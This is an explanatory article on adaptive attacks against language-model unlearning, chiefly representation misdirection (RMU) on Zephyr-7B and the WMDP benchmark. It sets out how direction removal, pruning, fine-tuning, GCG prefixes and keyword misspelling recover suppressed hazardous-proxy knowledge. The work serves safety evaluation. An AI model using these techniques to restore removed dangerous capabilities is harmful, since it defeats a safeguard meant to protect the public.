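# Attacks on language model unlearning that are designed around the unlearning method

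## What unlearning tries to do and what an adaptive attack is

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge but keeps its other abilities. A company might use it because someone has asked for their personal data to be deleted, because a publisher objects to the model reproducing its articles, or because the company worries that the model could help somebody build a weapon. With language models, the usual procedure is to train the finished model a little further against the unwanted material and then test it. If the model now fails questions it used to answer, the unlearning appears to have worked.

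When a model fails a test after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model but be blocked from coming out. The test score looks the same in both cases. An attack can sometimes distinguish them, because if someone recovers the answers without supplying any information about the subject, the answers must have been in the model already. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a criterion, counting unlearning as a failure if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or by changing them only with data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

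A successful attack shows that knowledge remained in the model, but a failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the attacker may have looked in the wrong place. So it matters whether the attacker knows how the unlearning was done.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Given "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a decent model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

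*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens between a model's input and its output. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to its input vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities.

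Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes reaches every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Changing a few early layers can therefore ruin the answer about Germany while leaving the later layers, and whatever they encode about Berlin, unchanged. Someone who can remove the disturbance this causes in the stream may recover the answer.

### The ideal, and why nobody reaches it

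Unlearning methods usually use two datasets, a forget set covering the knowledge to remove and a retain set covering knowledge to keep. For biosecurity, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) built its forget set from the research papers behind its test questions. Its retain set was plain Wikipedia text, because its unlearning method worked better when the two sets had little in common.

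The ideal result of unlearning is the model you would get by retraining from scratch on everything except the forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when the unlearned model's weights follow the same distribution, over the randomness of training, as the retrained model's. Matching the retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts isn't enough. But retraining a model with billions of parameters for each removal request is too expensive, and in practice researchers compare an unlearned model with the original one instead of a retrained one.

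The retraining ideal has problems besides the computation it requires. A request to forget a fact or a skill often doesn't correspond to any known list of documents, and as Xu and colleagues point out, a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed. A model trained without one atlas will still learn about Berlin from many other documents. Łucki and colleagues also object to a looser version of the ideal that compares only the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. A language model's outputs can show no trace of the material while its weights still store it, and an adversary can attack the weights.

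In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) sort approximate unlearning methods by how deeply the model forgets. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, traces of the material in the model's activations also weaken. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the material. They conclude that no method family in their survey achieves true forgetting.

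### Scrambling, lowering, refusing

Three approaches to approximate unlearning recur in the attack literature, and the Germany example will do to tell them apart.

One approach is to scramble the model's activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark, trains a few layers to output a large, fixed, randomly chosen vector on forget-set text. On retain-set text, it trains them to keep their original activations. When the model is asked about a forgotten topic, such as Germany, its later layers then receive something close to noise.

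Another approach directly lowers the probability of the answers. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that "Berlin" becomes less likely after "The capital of Germany is". The procedure has no built-in stopping point and can ruin the whole model. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a bounded form of gradient ascent that degrades the model much more slowly.

The remaining approach steers the model toward refusals. Developers can use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train on pairs of responses, with "I can't help with that" as the preferred response and "Berlin" as the rejected one. Or they can push the activations for forget-set questions toward the region they already occupy when the model refuses a request.

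Researchers disagree about whether each of these methods is meant to remove knowledge or only suppress it. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and refusal training as attempts at suppression. Li and colleagues had presented RMU as removing hazardous knowledge, but conceded that, because it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Ren and colleagues also argue that gradient ascent mostly suppresses knowledge, even though they class it as an attempt at removal.

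### Attacks that use knowledge of the method

A general-purpose attack is a recovery attempt that the attacker applies unchanged to any model, whatever unlearning method its developer used. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) has a typical set of four, which run on every model straight after unlearning:

- adding a steering vector to the activations;
- putting five worked examples on the topic into the prompt;
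- searching for a disruptive token string with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's own gradients to guide the search;
- testing whether the model's probabilities betray that a text was in its training data.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) relies on prompting alone, with eight styles of question that include role-play, appeals to authority and sentence completion.

A method-aware attack is designed around how a particular unlearning method works. For example, an attacker who knows that a model's developer used RMU might succeed by estimating the disturbance it causes and subtracting it. Rewording the question about Germany is unlikely to help, since any wording that is recognisably about Germany will cause the same disturbance. Method-aware attacks are a kind of adaptive attack, a term from earlier work on image classifiers, where attackers who took the defence into account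 defeated defences that had passed standard tests.

In practice, the two kinds of attack are not clearly separate. Łucki and colleagues adapted most of their attacks from known ways of breaking safety training, making small changes with unlearning in mind. For example, they moved GCG's optimised string from the end of the prompt to the beginning, because RMU's disturbance persists once hazardous text has triggered it. They also tried fine-tuning on unrelated text, which requires no knowledge of the unlearning method. Tailoring an attack to the method doesn't guarantee that it will be stronger either. In *RepSelect* (2026), the attack labelled adaptive was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case.

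An attacker's knowledge of the unlearning method is also separate from their access to the model. Shankar and colleagues describe a "gray-box" adversary who has no access to the model's internals but may know which unlearning procedure its developer applied. They ask for tests that use adaptive adversaries with that knowledge instead of fixed lists of prompts. Most published method-aware attacks assume far more access. Łucki and colleagues give the attacker the weights of the unlearned model, the freedom to edit its activations while it runs, and either the original model from before unlearning or a stand-in made by fine-tuning the protection away.

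Assuming access to the original model makes sense for an auditor, because comparing activations before and after unlearning is the most direct way to see what the method did. It makes less sense for someone trying to recover the removed knowledge, who could get it from the original model directly. Some of the attacks also work without the original model. One example is a version of direction removal, which deletes the part of every activation that lies along one chosen vector. Łucki and colleagues built a version that chooses this vector by contrasting the unlearned model's activations on forget-set questions with those on harmless text.

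Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that serves its model over the internet, where an attacker sees only output tokens and their logits. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks assume more access than this. Their results are good evidence about what remains in the weights, and they apply directly to any model whose weights are public. They are weaker evidence that a customer of a hosted service could get the same knowledge out.

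### The Zephyr test bed

Much of the measured evidence comes from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer studies add other models; *RepSelect* uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Researchers still use Zephyr, partly because Li and colleagues published a version with RMU already applied, so different groups can attack the same target.

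The test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are proxies because they cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, and the benchmark's developers filtered out anything sensitive. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

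The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four tokens A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. Because the evaluator doesn't use the model's written output, a model that would have refused or produced gibberish still gets a score. This lets the test detect knowledge that the model doesn't express. However, an attack that restores the score doesn't necessarily restore the model's ability to explain anything.

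Researchers run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, alongside WMDP to distinguish forgetting from general damage to the model. A broken model will score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, as if it had forgotten the material, but it will also score about 25% on MMLU.

Łucki and colleagues took the published RMU model and trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves, on multiple-choice questions that an OpenAI model wrote from the WMDP documents. Their NPO includes an extra term for the retain set, since plain NPO soon ruined the model. DPO is in the comparison as an example of ordinary safety training. If unlearning removes knowledge and refusal training only covers it up, the unlearned models ought to hold out better. Before any attack, the accuracies were these:

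| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| After NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| After DPO | 27.9% | 49.7% |

The three treated models' scores on WMDP-Bio are hard to tell apart, because with 1,273 questions the standard error of a score is about 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues report 63.7% and 31.2% for Zephyr before and after RMU, which shows roughly how much scores vary between papers. The models differ more on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. RMU lowered that score by one point, NPO by six and DPO by more than eight, so some of the drop in WMDP-Bio scores under NPO and DPO may come from general damage to the model.

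Attacks on different models start from slightly different accuracies, so we compare them by the share of the gap recovered, which is the accuracy an attack regains divided by the accuracy that unlearning removed. For example, RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, a gap of 34.5 points. One of the attacks by Łucki and colleagues deletes the small set of weights that matter for forget-set text but not for general questions. It raised the RMU model's accuracy to 54.0%, regaining 24.1 points, or about 70% of the gap. The share can go slightly above 100% if an attacked model beats the original.

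The measure isn't very useful when the gap is narrow. Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. That gap is only 15.8 points, so a one-point change due to chance is 6% of it, compared with 3% in biology. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology for this reason.

A high share can also mislead if it is read without the model's MMLU score, which measures general accuracy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model whose general accuracy was only 26.3% after gradient ascent had badly damaged it. A short round of fine-tuning raised its score on the forgotten material by 16.5 points and its general accuracy to 54.5%. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model, so the 16.5-point gain could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

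## Removing the noise that representation misdirection adds

RMU is a natural place to begin because its training objective shows what kind of disturbance to look for in the unlearned model. It is also one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method.

### The loss, term by term

To apply RMU, a developer starts with two identical copies of the model, trains one and leaves the other frozen. At one chosen layer, let h be a token's activation in the copy under training, and h₀ the same token's activation in the frozen copy. Training then minimises

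loss = (average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens) + α × (average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain-set tokens)

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

The first term is smallest when every token of forget-set text has the same activation, c·u, where u is a vector of length 1 and c sets the target's length. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, the developer draws u once, before training, by picking a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry and rescaling the result. The vector is unrelated to the forgotten subject. The second term is smallest when ordinary text produces the same activations as before unlearning, and α sets this term's weight relative to the first.

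Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, use c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr, compute the loss at layer 7, and train for 500 updates on batches of four texts. The loss therefore weights a deviation on retain-set text 1,200 times as heavily as an equally large one on forget-set text. Training changes only the feed-forward output matrices in layers 5, 6 and 7, which write into the residual stream. The other 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers, including every layer after layer 7, keep their original weights.

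The method only works if c is large compared with the activations it replaces. Dang and colleagues tried each layer from the third to the last and found that RMU with c = 6.5 works up to about layer 10. Beyond that, the activations are already longer than 6.5, the first term of the loss stops falling, and the model keeps its knowledge. They therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which keeps the target along a single vector u but sets its length to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length, usually five times. At layer 7, it lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU.

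### What happens inside the model

In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai ran the original and the unlearned Zephyr on the same hazardous prompts and compared their activations layer by layer. Łucki and colleagues use this experiment as a point of comparison. The two models diverge sharply in the output of layer 7, where the unlearned model's activations change direction and become much longer, as the loss would lead one to expect. Dang and colleagues found that forget-set activations line up more closely with u as c increases.

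The disturbance starts abruptly within a prompt. Łucki and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between tokens' activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a biology question containing the word "virulence", the tokens before that word have distinct activations after layer 7. From the word's first token onward, nearly all the tokens have similarities above 0.8 with one another, except a few chat-formatting tokens. The original model doesn't show this pattern. Later layers transform the disturbed activations further, and their average similarity falls to about 0.3 by the end of the model.

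The output turns to gibberish, sometimes after a delay. When Łucki and colleagues asked the unlearned model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines produced only broken fragments. They suspect a feedback loop in which the model's own mildly suspicious words trigger more noise. The question was harmless, so the altered layers must be responding to something other than bad intent.

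Dang and colleagues also generated 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP and recorded the highest logit at every step. These maximum logits were lower and varied less in the RMU model than in the original, which they interpret as low confidence in the next token.

Reading the activations alone recovers little knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a layer's activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They found that the probes scored only slightly above chance, and concluded that their unlearning does more than superficially hide information. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an earlier layer's activations to see which answer they would produce. At its best layer, the lens scored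 66.2% on the original Zephyr and 31.8% on the RMU model.

But these tests can't show whether the answer is missing from the weights. If noise scrambles the question before it reaches the later layers, those layers never compute the answer, so a probe can't detect it even if the weights still store it. To check, the attacker has to remove the noise from the input to those layers and then run them.

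### Deleting a direction

RMU pushes all forget-set activations toward one vector, so the clean-up can be very simple. It takes four steps:

1. Run the original and the unlearned model on a set of forget-set prompts and record the activations at the same layer.
2. Subtract the original activations from the unlearned ones and average the differences. What is particular to each prompt mostly cancels out, and what RMU adds to all of them remains.
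3. Divide the average by its length to get a vector r of length 1.
4. While the unlearned model runs, replace each activation h by h − (h·r)r.

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, so the last step removes exactly that component and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. An attacker who has the weights can also make the change permanent by editing the matrices so that no layer can add anything along r.

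Suppose a three-dimensional activation for the question about Germany is (2, 1, 1), and the later layers need the first two numbers to find "Berlin". RMU adds 10 along the third axis, so the activation becomes (2, 1, 11). The first two numbers haven't changed, but each transformer block first rescales its input to a standard length, and the vector is now 11.2 long instead of 2.4. The useful part falls from about 91% of the vector's length to about 20%. After rescaling to length 1, the later layers receive roughly (0.18, 0.09, 0.98) instead of (0.82, 0.41, 0.41).

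Here r is (0, 0, 1) and h·r is 11, so removal gives (2, 1, 0). Rescaling turns this into (0.89, 0.45, 0), which is close to the original input. The attack also deletes the 1 that was on the third axis before RMU changed it. This loss is noticeable in three dimensions, but Zephyr's activations have thousands, and losing one rarely matters much.

The attacker could instead subtract 10 from the third number and recover (2, 1, 1) exactly, but they would need to know how much noise each token carries, and the same subtraction would corrupt ordinary text, which carries none. Deleting the whole component works for any amount of noise, including zero, so a developer gains little against this attack by choosing a larger c. A larger c should, if anything, make r easier to estimate.

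### Why there is anything left to recover

The example assumed that RMU adds noise to the activation, but the first term of RMU's loss reaches zero only when the activation equals the noise. *Forget What Comes Next* similarly describes RMU as collapsing forget-set activations to a single point. If training fully achieved this, direction removal could not work. The argument below is inferred from the loss and has not been tested experimentally here.

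A second question, about Spain, might have the original activation (1, 2, 1). If RMU replaced both activations with (0, 0, 10), removing the noise would turn both into (0, 0, 0). The later layers would then get the same input for Germany and Spain, and no attack at that point could make them answer "Berlin" to one and "Madrid" to the other. Some information might still reach them from tokens before the noise starts, but in a multiple-choice question the answer options usually come after that point.

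So when removal brings the answers back, the activations must have kept something specific to each question, though it can be small. Suppose training reaches (0.2, 0.1, 10) for Germany and (0.1, 0.2, 10) for Spain. The squared distance to the target (0, 0, 10) has fallen from 86 to 0.05, so more than 99.9% of the forget loss is gone. Yet removal gives (0.2, 0.1, 0) for Germany, which the next block rescales to (0.89, 0.45, 0), exactly what it received in the first example. Rescaling amplifies the useful part once the noise is gone, whereas it shrank that part while the noise was present.

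The attacker needs an accurate r. If the estimated direction is five degrees off, removal leaves about 0.87 of the 10 units of noise, which is several times the length of the useful part. The estimate must be more accurate when the noise is larger relative to the useful part.

The activations of the published RMU model seem to be far from pure noise. If the activations of two tokens share a common part and their remaining parts are unrelated, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means that the remaining parts are half as long as the common one. Łucki and colleagues measured similarities above 0.8, so half is an upper estimate, but the remaining parts can still be large enough to hold information about the question. The theoretical analysis by Dang and colleagues treats everything other than c·u as a small random error, but the recovery results suggest that a good part of it represents the original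 question.

Training may stop short of c·u because reaching it exactly would require layers 5 to 7 to cancel everything the earlier layers had written into the residual stream, which differs for each token. Adding one large vector whenever a suspicious word appears is much easier to learn.

### One direction for the whole model

Arditi and Chughtai ran the first version of the attack over a few days and presented it as an informal exploration. They averaged activation differences at the last token of each prompt to estimate one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, then deleted both directions throughout the model. The activations returned most of the way to the original model's, in both direction and length, and the model stopped producing gibberish.

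When the repaired model answered coherently, its answer didn't always match the original model's. In response to one biology question, it wrote a fluent sentence denying the existence of a fact that the original model had stated. On WMDP, the attack recovered about 71% of the gap in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

Arditi and Chughtai concluded from the remaining gap that RMU works at two levels. At the shallow level, it floods the residual stream with noise, and removing the noise undoes this effect. It also keeps some knowledge out of reach at a deeper level, even after the noise is gone. They suggested that this happens because RMU retrains only the output side of the feed-forward neurons, so a neuron that used to write something useful on hazardous text may now write noise instead. Removing the noise wouldn't restore what the neuron used to write. Their preliminary tests of this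 idea were inconclusive.

### One direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues' main change was to estimate a separate direction after every layer. They used activations from multiple-choice questions on forget-set topics, but first had to remove some outliers, because Zephyr's activations for the start-of-text token and the first line breaks are extreme enough to distort the average. The table gives their results for the RMU model, with the share of the gap calculated from the original model's 64.4%.

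| Attack on the RMU model | WMDP-Bio | Share of the gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | – | 57.1% |
| One direction, deleted at all layers | 54.2% | 70% | – |
| One direction per layer | 64.7% | 101% | 57.3% |
| Layer 7's direction only | 56.7% | 78% | – |
| Without the original model, contrast with Wikipedia text | 52.5% | 66% | 52.4% |
| Without the original model, contrast with MMLU questions | 54.6% | 72% | 53.7% |

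Łucki and colleagues credit the single-direction figure of 70% to Arditi and Chughtai, who reported 71% themselves. Using a separate direction for each layer closes the gap without reducing general accuracy. In cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering about 93% of the narrow gap to the original model's 42.6%. When Łucki and colleagues put the questions in Zephyr's chat format, the biology score reached 63.0% out of a possible 63.5%. The attack recovers much less from models treated with NPO or DPO.

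This weakens the case that part of the unlearning was deep. A finer version of Arditi and Chughtai's attack recovered nearly all of the knowledge that theirs could not, so that knowledge was still in the model. The limits of the original attack explain the 29% left unrecovered in biology and most of the 55% in cybersecurity.

The extra directions could not have supplied the answers to 1,273 separate questions, because each direction is an average over many questions and the attack deletes the same directions for every question. At most, deleting them could bias the model toward one of the four answer letters, which wouldn't raise accuracy from 30% to 65%.

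The layer-by-layer results suggest why removing a single direction was not enough. Łucki and colleagues found that they could restrict the attack to layers 5, 6 and 7, the ones RMU had altered, and still recover everything. Attacking layer 7 alone reached only 56.7%, close to the single-direction result. So layers 5 and 6 probably add disturbances of their own, small enough to overlook in a plot of activation lengths. The loss constrains only the output of layer 7, so these earlier disturbances need not point along u. If an attacker removes the noise only after layer 7, layers 6 and 7 have already processed disturbed input.

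Some version of the deep part could survive in free text, which these multiple-choice scores don't test. Arditi and Chughtai's repaired model gave a fluent denial, which suggests this is possible, although they used the weaker form of the attack.

An attacker who doesn't have the original model has to contrast forget-set questions with harmless text instead, as in the last two rows of the table. The activations for the two differ in topic and style as well as in the noise, so r also picks up directions that the model needs. That would explain why MMLU drops by three to five points. MMLU questions work better than Wikipedia as the harmless text, presumably because both sides are then multiple-choice questions and the format cancels out. The attack still recovers two-thirds or more of the gap in biology, and 64% to 78% in cybersecurity.

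Łucki and colleagues also tried the first principal component, the direction along which the collected activations vary most. This reached 53.7% with the chat format but only 34.1% without it. The noise dominates the variation when the chat format is used, but an attacker who relied on this shortcut without the chat format would have concluded that RMU was robust.

### The attacker RMU's developers had in mind

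One of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the original work had mostly considered a different attacker, a customer who fine-tunes a company's model through an online interface. The customer may put hazardous knowledge into the model, but the company keeps the weights and can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, before it serves the result. The customer can't delete directions from the activations, so the developers had tested only probes and GCG. (GCG fails on RMU because the noise leaves hardly any useful gradient.) Another comment from the RMU side pointed out that the paper had acknowledged the method's weakness against attackers who hold the weights and had included an experiment showing it.

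The reply fairly describes what RMU was for, but it doesn't support the claim that the knowledge is gone. The developer who replied seemed to partly agree, and wondered whether RMU still counted as an unlearning method or belonged with "circuit breaking", a related technique that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. The circuit-breaking label fits the measurements well, since the altered layers detect certain words and add noise in response.

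### Targets that carry a meaning

If RMU's problem were the randomness of its target, a meaningful target might work better. An early version of the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues describes Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, a predecessor of RMU that used such a target. It computed the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" the same topic, then trained the model to add that difference to its activations on hazardous text.

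In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also use meaningful targets, but to study what else a model learns when its developer pushes forget-set activations toward a vector that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. To find the vector, they train a simple classifier to tell two sets of prompts apart at layer 7 and take its weights, scaled to length 1. Their main method, Representational Addition, uses the target h₀ + c·v, where h₀ is the original activation and v is the concept vector. RMU's target does not include the original activation.

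The side effects are large. One of their vectors represents the instruction to name a country's capital. Given only a country's name and the word "Label", the original Zephyr produced the capital 24.6% of the time. After unlearning with this vector, it did so 69.0% of the time, and its average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 27.4%.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether the vector has to stay the same throughout training. With a fixed random vector, average WMDP accuracy fell to 26.5%. When they drew a new random vector at every step, accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the activations hardly moved, because each update undid the previous ones. This kind of unlearning therefore requires the developer to use one direction throughout training, and the attack is designed to find a single shared direction.

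Direction removal restored nearly everything, as one would expect given that the target contains the original activation. Dang and colleagues attacked four such models, giving the attacker the original model and part of the forget set. The original model scored 63.9% on WMDP-Bio.

| Vector added | No attack | Direction removal | Pruning | Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
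| Random | 26.8% | 62.8% | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% | 25.3% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 29.1% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 62.5% | 47.6% | 44.8% |

Direction removal recovered between 96% and nearly 100% of the gap for every vector. Pruning (deleting the weights that matter only for forget-set text) recovered less, but still more than half. Models with a meaningful vector resisted fine-tuning on five texts better, and the attack failed completely against the model with the truthfulness vector. Fine-tuning on somewhat more forget-set or related texts restored the knowledge in full, but fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not. Dang and colleagues concede that their methods, which they did not design to be robust, may only mask knowledge.

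The paper's second method, Representational Ablation, resisted direction removal better. Its target is h₀ − c(h₀·v)v. Setting c = 1 would delete the component along v, as the attack does. For truthfulness in Zephyr, the paper uses c = 50, which reverses the component and makes it 49 times as long. Direction removal raised this model's WMDP-Bio score from 39.8% to 54.4%, recovering about 61% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

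The geometry probably explains this, though Dang and colleagues don't test it. If v is the third axis, the target for an activation of (2, 1, 1) is (2, 1, −49), and the target for (2, 1, −1) is (2, 1, 49). These shifts are both 50 units along v but in opposite directions, so the average difference between unlearned and original activations is zero and the attacker's estimate misses the disturbance. An attacker who knew the formula could look for the direction of greatest variation instead of the average. In practice this was unnecessary, because fine-tuning on five forget-set texts raised the same model to 63.8%.

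The attacks also worked across subjects. Dang and colleagues estimated directions from cybersecurity questions only, removed them from the models in the table, and tested those models on biology. Accuracy was between 62.1% and 64.1%, as high as when they had used biology questions. Removing directions estimated from biology questions raised cybersecurity accuracy from between 25% and 27% to between 40% and 42%, compared with 43.3% for the original model. Cybersecurity questions contain no virology, so the biology result is strong evidence that the biology knowledge was still in the weights. It also means that an attacker wouldn't need any hazardous biology text to recover that knowledge.

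These results fit a model in which both subjects share one added vector, so finding it for one subject also finds it for the other. RMU's published Zephyr model has a separate direction for each subject, which should weaken the carry-over but not eliminate it. RMU draws only positive entries for its vectors, and two vectors drawn that way in thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Deleting one direction would therefore shorten the other vector by about a third. An attacker who wanted both subjects back would do better to estimate both directions, as Arditi and Chughtai did.

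## Prompts that keep the noise from being triggered

Direction removal requires control over the model's activations while it runs. Customers of a hosted service don't have that control, but they can write prompts. If the right text kept RMU's altered layers from adding noise, the later layers would receive a usable question and could answer it. GCG is the usual tool for finding such text, and when it failed on RMU, Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU was resilient.

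### How GCG searches for a string

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG as a way around refusals. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about capital cities. The attacker adds 20 filler tokens after the question and chooses a target string for the filler to produce, such as "Sure, here is the capital of Germany". The target doesn't contain the answer, but the attacker hopes that a model that has started to comply will continue. The target repeats the request because filler that only had to produce "Sure" might do so by making the model ignore the question.

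The search tries to minimise

loss = −log P(target string | question + filler tokens)

by changing one filler token at a time:

1. For each position, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token took the position.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these candidates and run the model on each to get the true loss.
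4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then start again.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 640,000 possible swaps at each step, and the attacker tests 512 of them. The estimates only have to be better than chance, because the third step checks them.

The attacker can also optimise one string for many questions by summing their losses, adding a new question each time the string works on the earlier ones. Strings optimised this way on 25 harmful requests also worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open chat models.

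### Why the search fails on RMU

Li and colleagues tried GCG on Yi-34B, a larger open model, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, both adjusted so that the original model refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on a data-centre GPU. Two prompts are a small sample, but the difference is large enough to need explaining.

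Dang and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2024 analysis of RMU. They assume that unlearning has succeeded so well that every token of a forget-set prompt has the activation c·u + ε at the chosen layer, where c·u is RMU's fixed noise vector and ε is a small random error. If g stands for everything the model computes after that layer, the logits are approximately

g(c·u) + J·ε

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives at c·u. The first part is the same for every prompt and the second is random, so the logits contain no information about the question. Dang and colleagues infer that the model will have low confidence in its next token, as networks often do on unfamiliar inputs.

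The formula alone doesn't establish low confidence, because g(c·u) could strongly favour one token, and the model would then give the same wrong answer to everything with great certainty. The paper's measurements support the claim, since maximum logits were lower in the RMU model than in the original. This evidence is indirect, because a token's probability depends on the differences between logits, not on how high they are.

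The same assumption explains why gradients are of so little use to GCG. Swapping a token can change only ε, because the developer fixed c·u before training, and the smaller ε is, the less any swap affects the loss. In the earlier toy example, training left the question about Germany with the activation (0.2, 0.1, 10), which the next block rescales to about (0.02, 0.01, 1). A swap that doubled the useful part would turn this into (0.04, 0.02, 1), which is still almost entirely noise. Dang and colleagues cite the failed attack on Yi-34B as implicit confirmation.

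But this argument holds whether or not the model still has the knowledge. The later layers receive noise in both cases, so the gradients would be just as flat even if those layers still stored "Berlin". An attack's failure to get a usable gradient therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise-based unlearning can look misleadingly good in tests with GCG. Dang and colleagues argue convincingly that RMU makes gradient-guided attacks harder, but their argument doesn't support their description of RMU as erasing the knowledge.

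In the published Zephyr model, the gradients are more likely to be weak or misleading than zero, because direction removal succeeds on that model, which implies that its ε isn't purely random.

GCG is also handicapped by placing its string after the question. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the string can't change the activations of the question's own words. If one of those words triggers the noise, the noise is already there when the model reaches the string, and it affects the string's tokens too.

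The target string is also poorly suited to RMU. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin a compliant reply, which is often enough to get past a refusal. But when Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model a question and the beginning of a correct answer, at various lengths, it still continued with gibberish. Even a search that reached its target would probably have left the noise in place.

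### What triggers the noise

Once a suspicious word triggers the noise, the noise stays on for the rest of the prompt, so an attacker who wants a usable answer has to avoid triggering it anywhere in the question.

Łucki and colleagues first tried simple jailbreaks by hand. They paraphrased questions to avoid keywords, translated them into less common languages, added malicious examples to the prompt and rearranged the chat format. None of this helped much. Changing the spelling of keywords so that the model split them into unusual tokens worked to some extent, which suggests that the altered layers, which come early in the model, respond largely to the surface form of words.

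The results in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* are consistent with this. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) put worked biology examples before the test questions. The published RMU Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 31.7% to 24.9% when the examples were other questions from the hazardous test set, but only to 28.6% when they were school and college biology questions. The original model lost at most about two percentage points in either case. The effect was larger on 100 advanced but safe biology questions, where the RMU model's accuracy fell from 47% to about 25%. The examples presumably contained trigger words, so the noise was already on when the model reached the question.

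This sensitivity may not be unique to RMU, since a variant of NPO fell from 67% to 25% on the same safe questions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares both kinds of unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. During training, the model learns to associate forget-set tokens with the disrupted state, and a single such token in an otherwise harmless question can then disrupt its answer. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep those tokens out of the prompt.

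### A prefix designed around the noise

Łucki and colleagues' enhanced GCG still searches over tokens but puts the resulting string at the start of the prompt. The attention blocks carry information from this prefix forward to any trigger word that follows. Just as the word "bank" has different activations after "river" than after "savings", a suitable prefix might change a trigger word's activations enough that the altered layers no longer respond to it.

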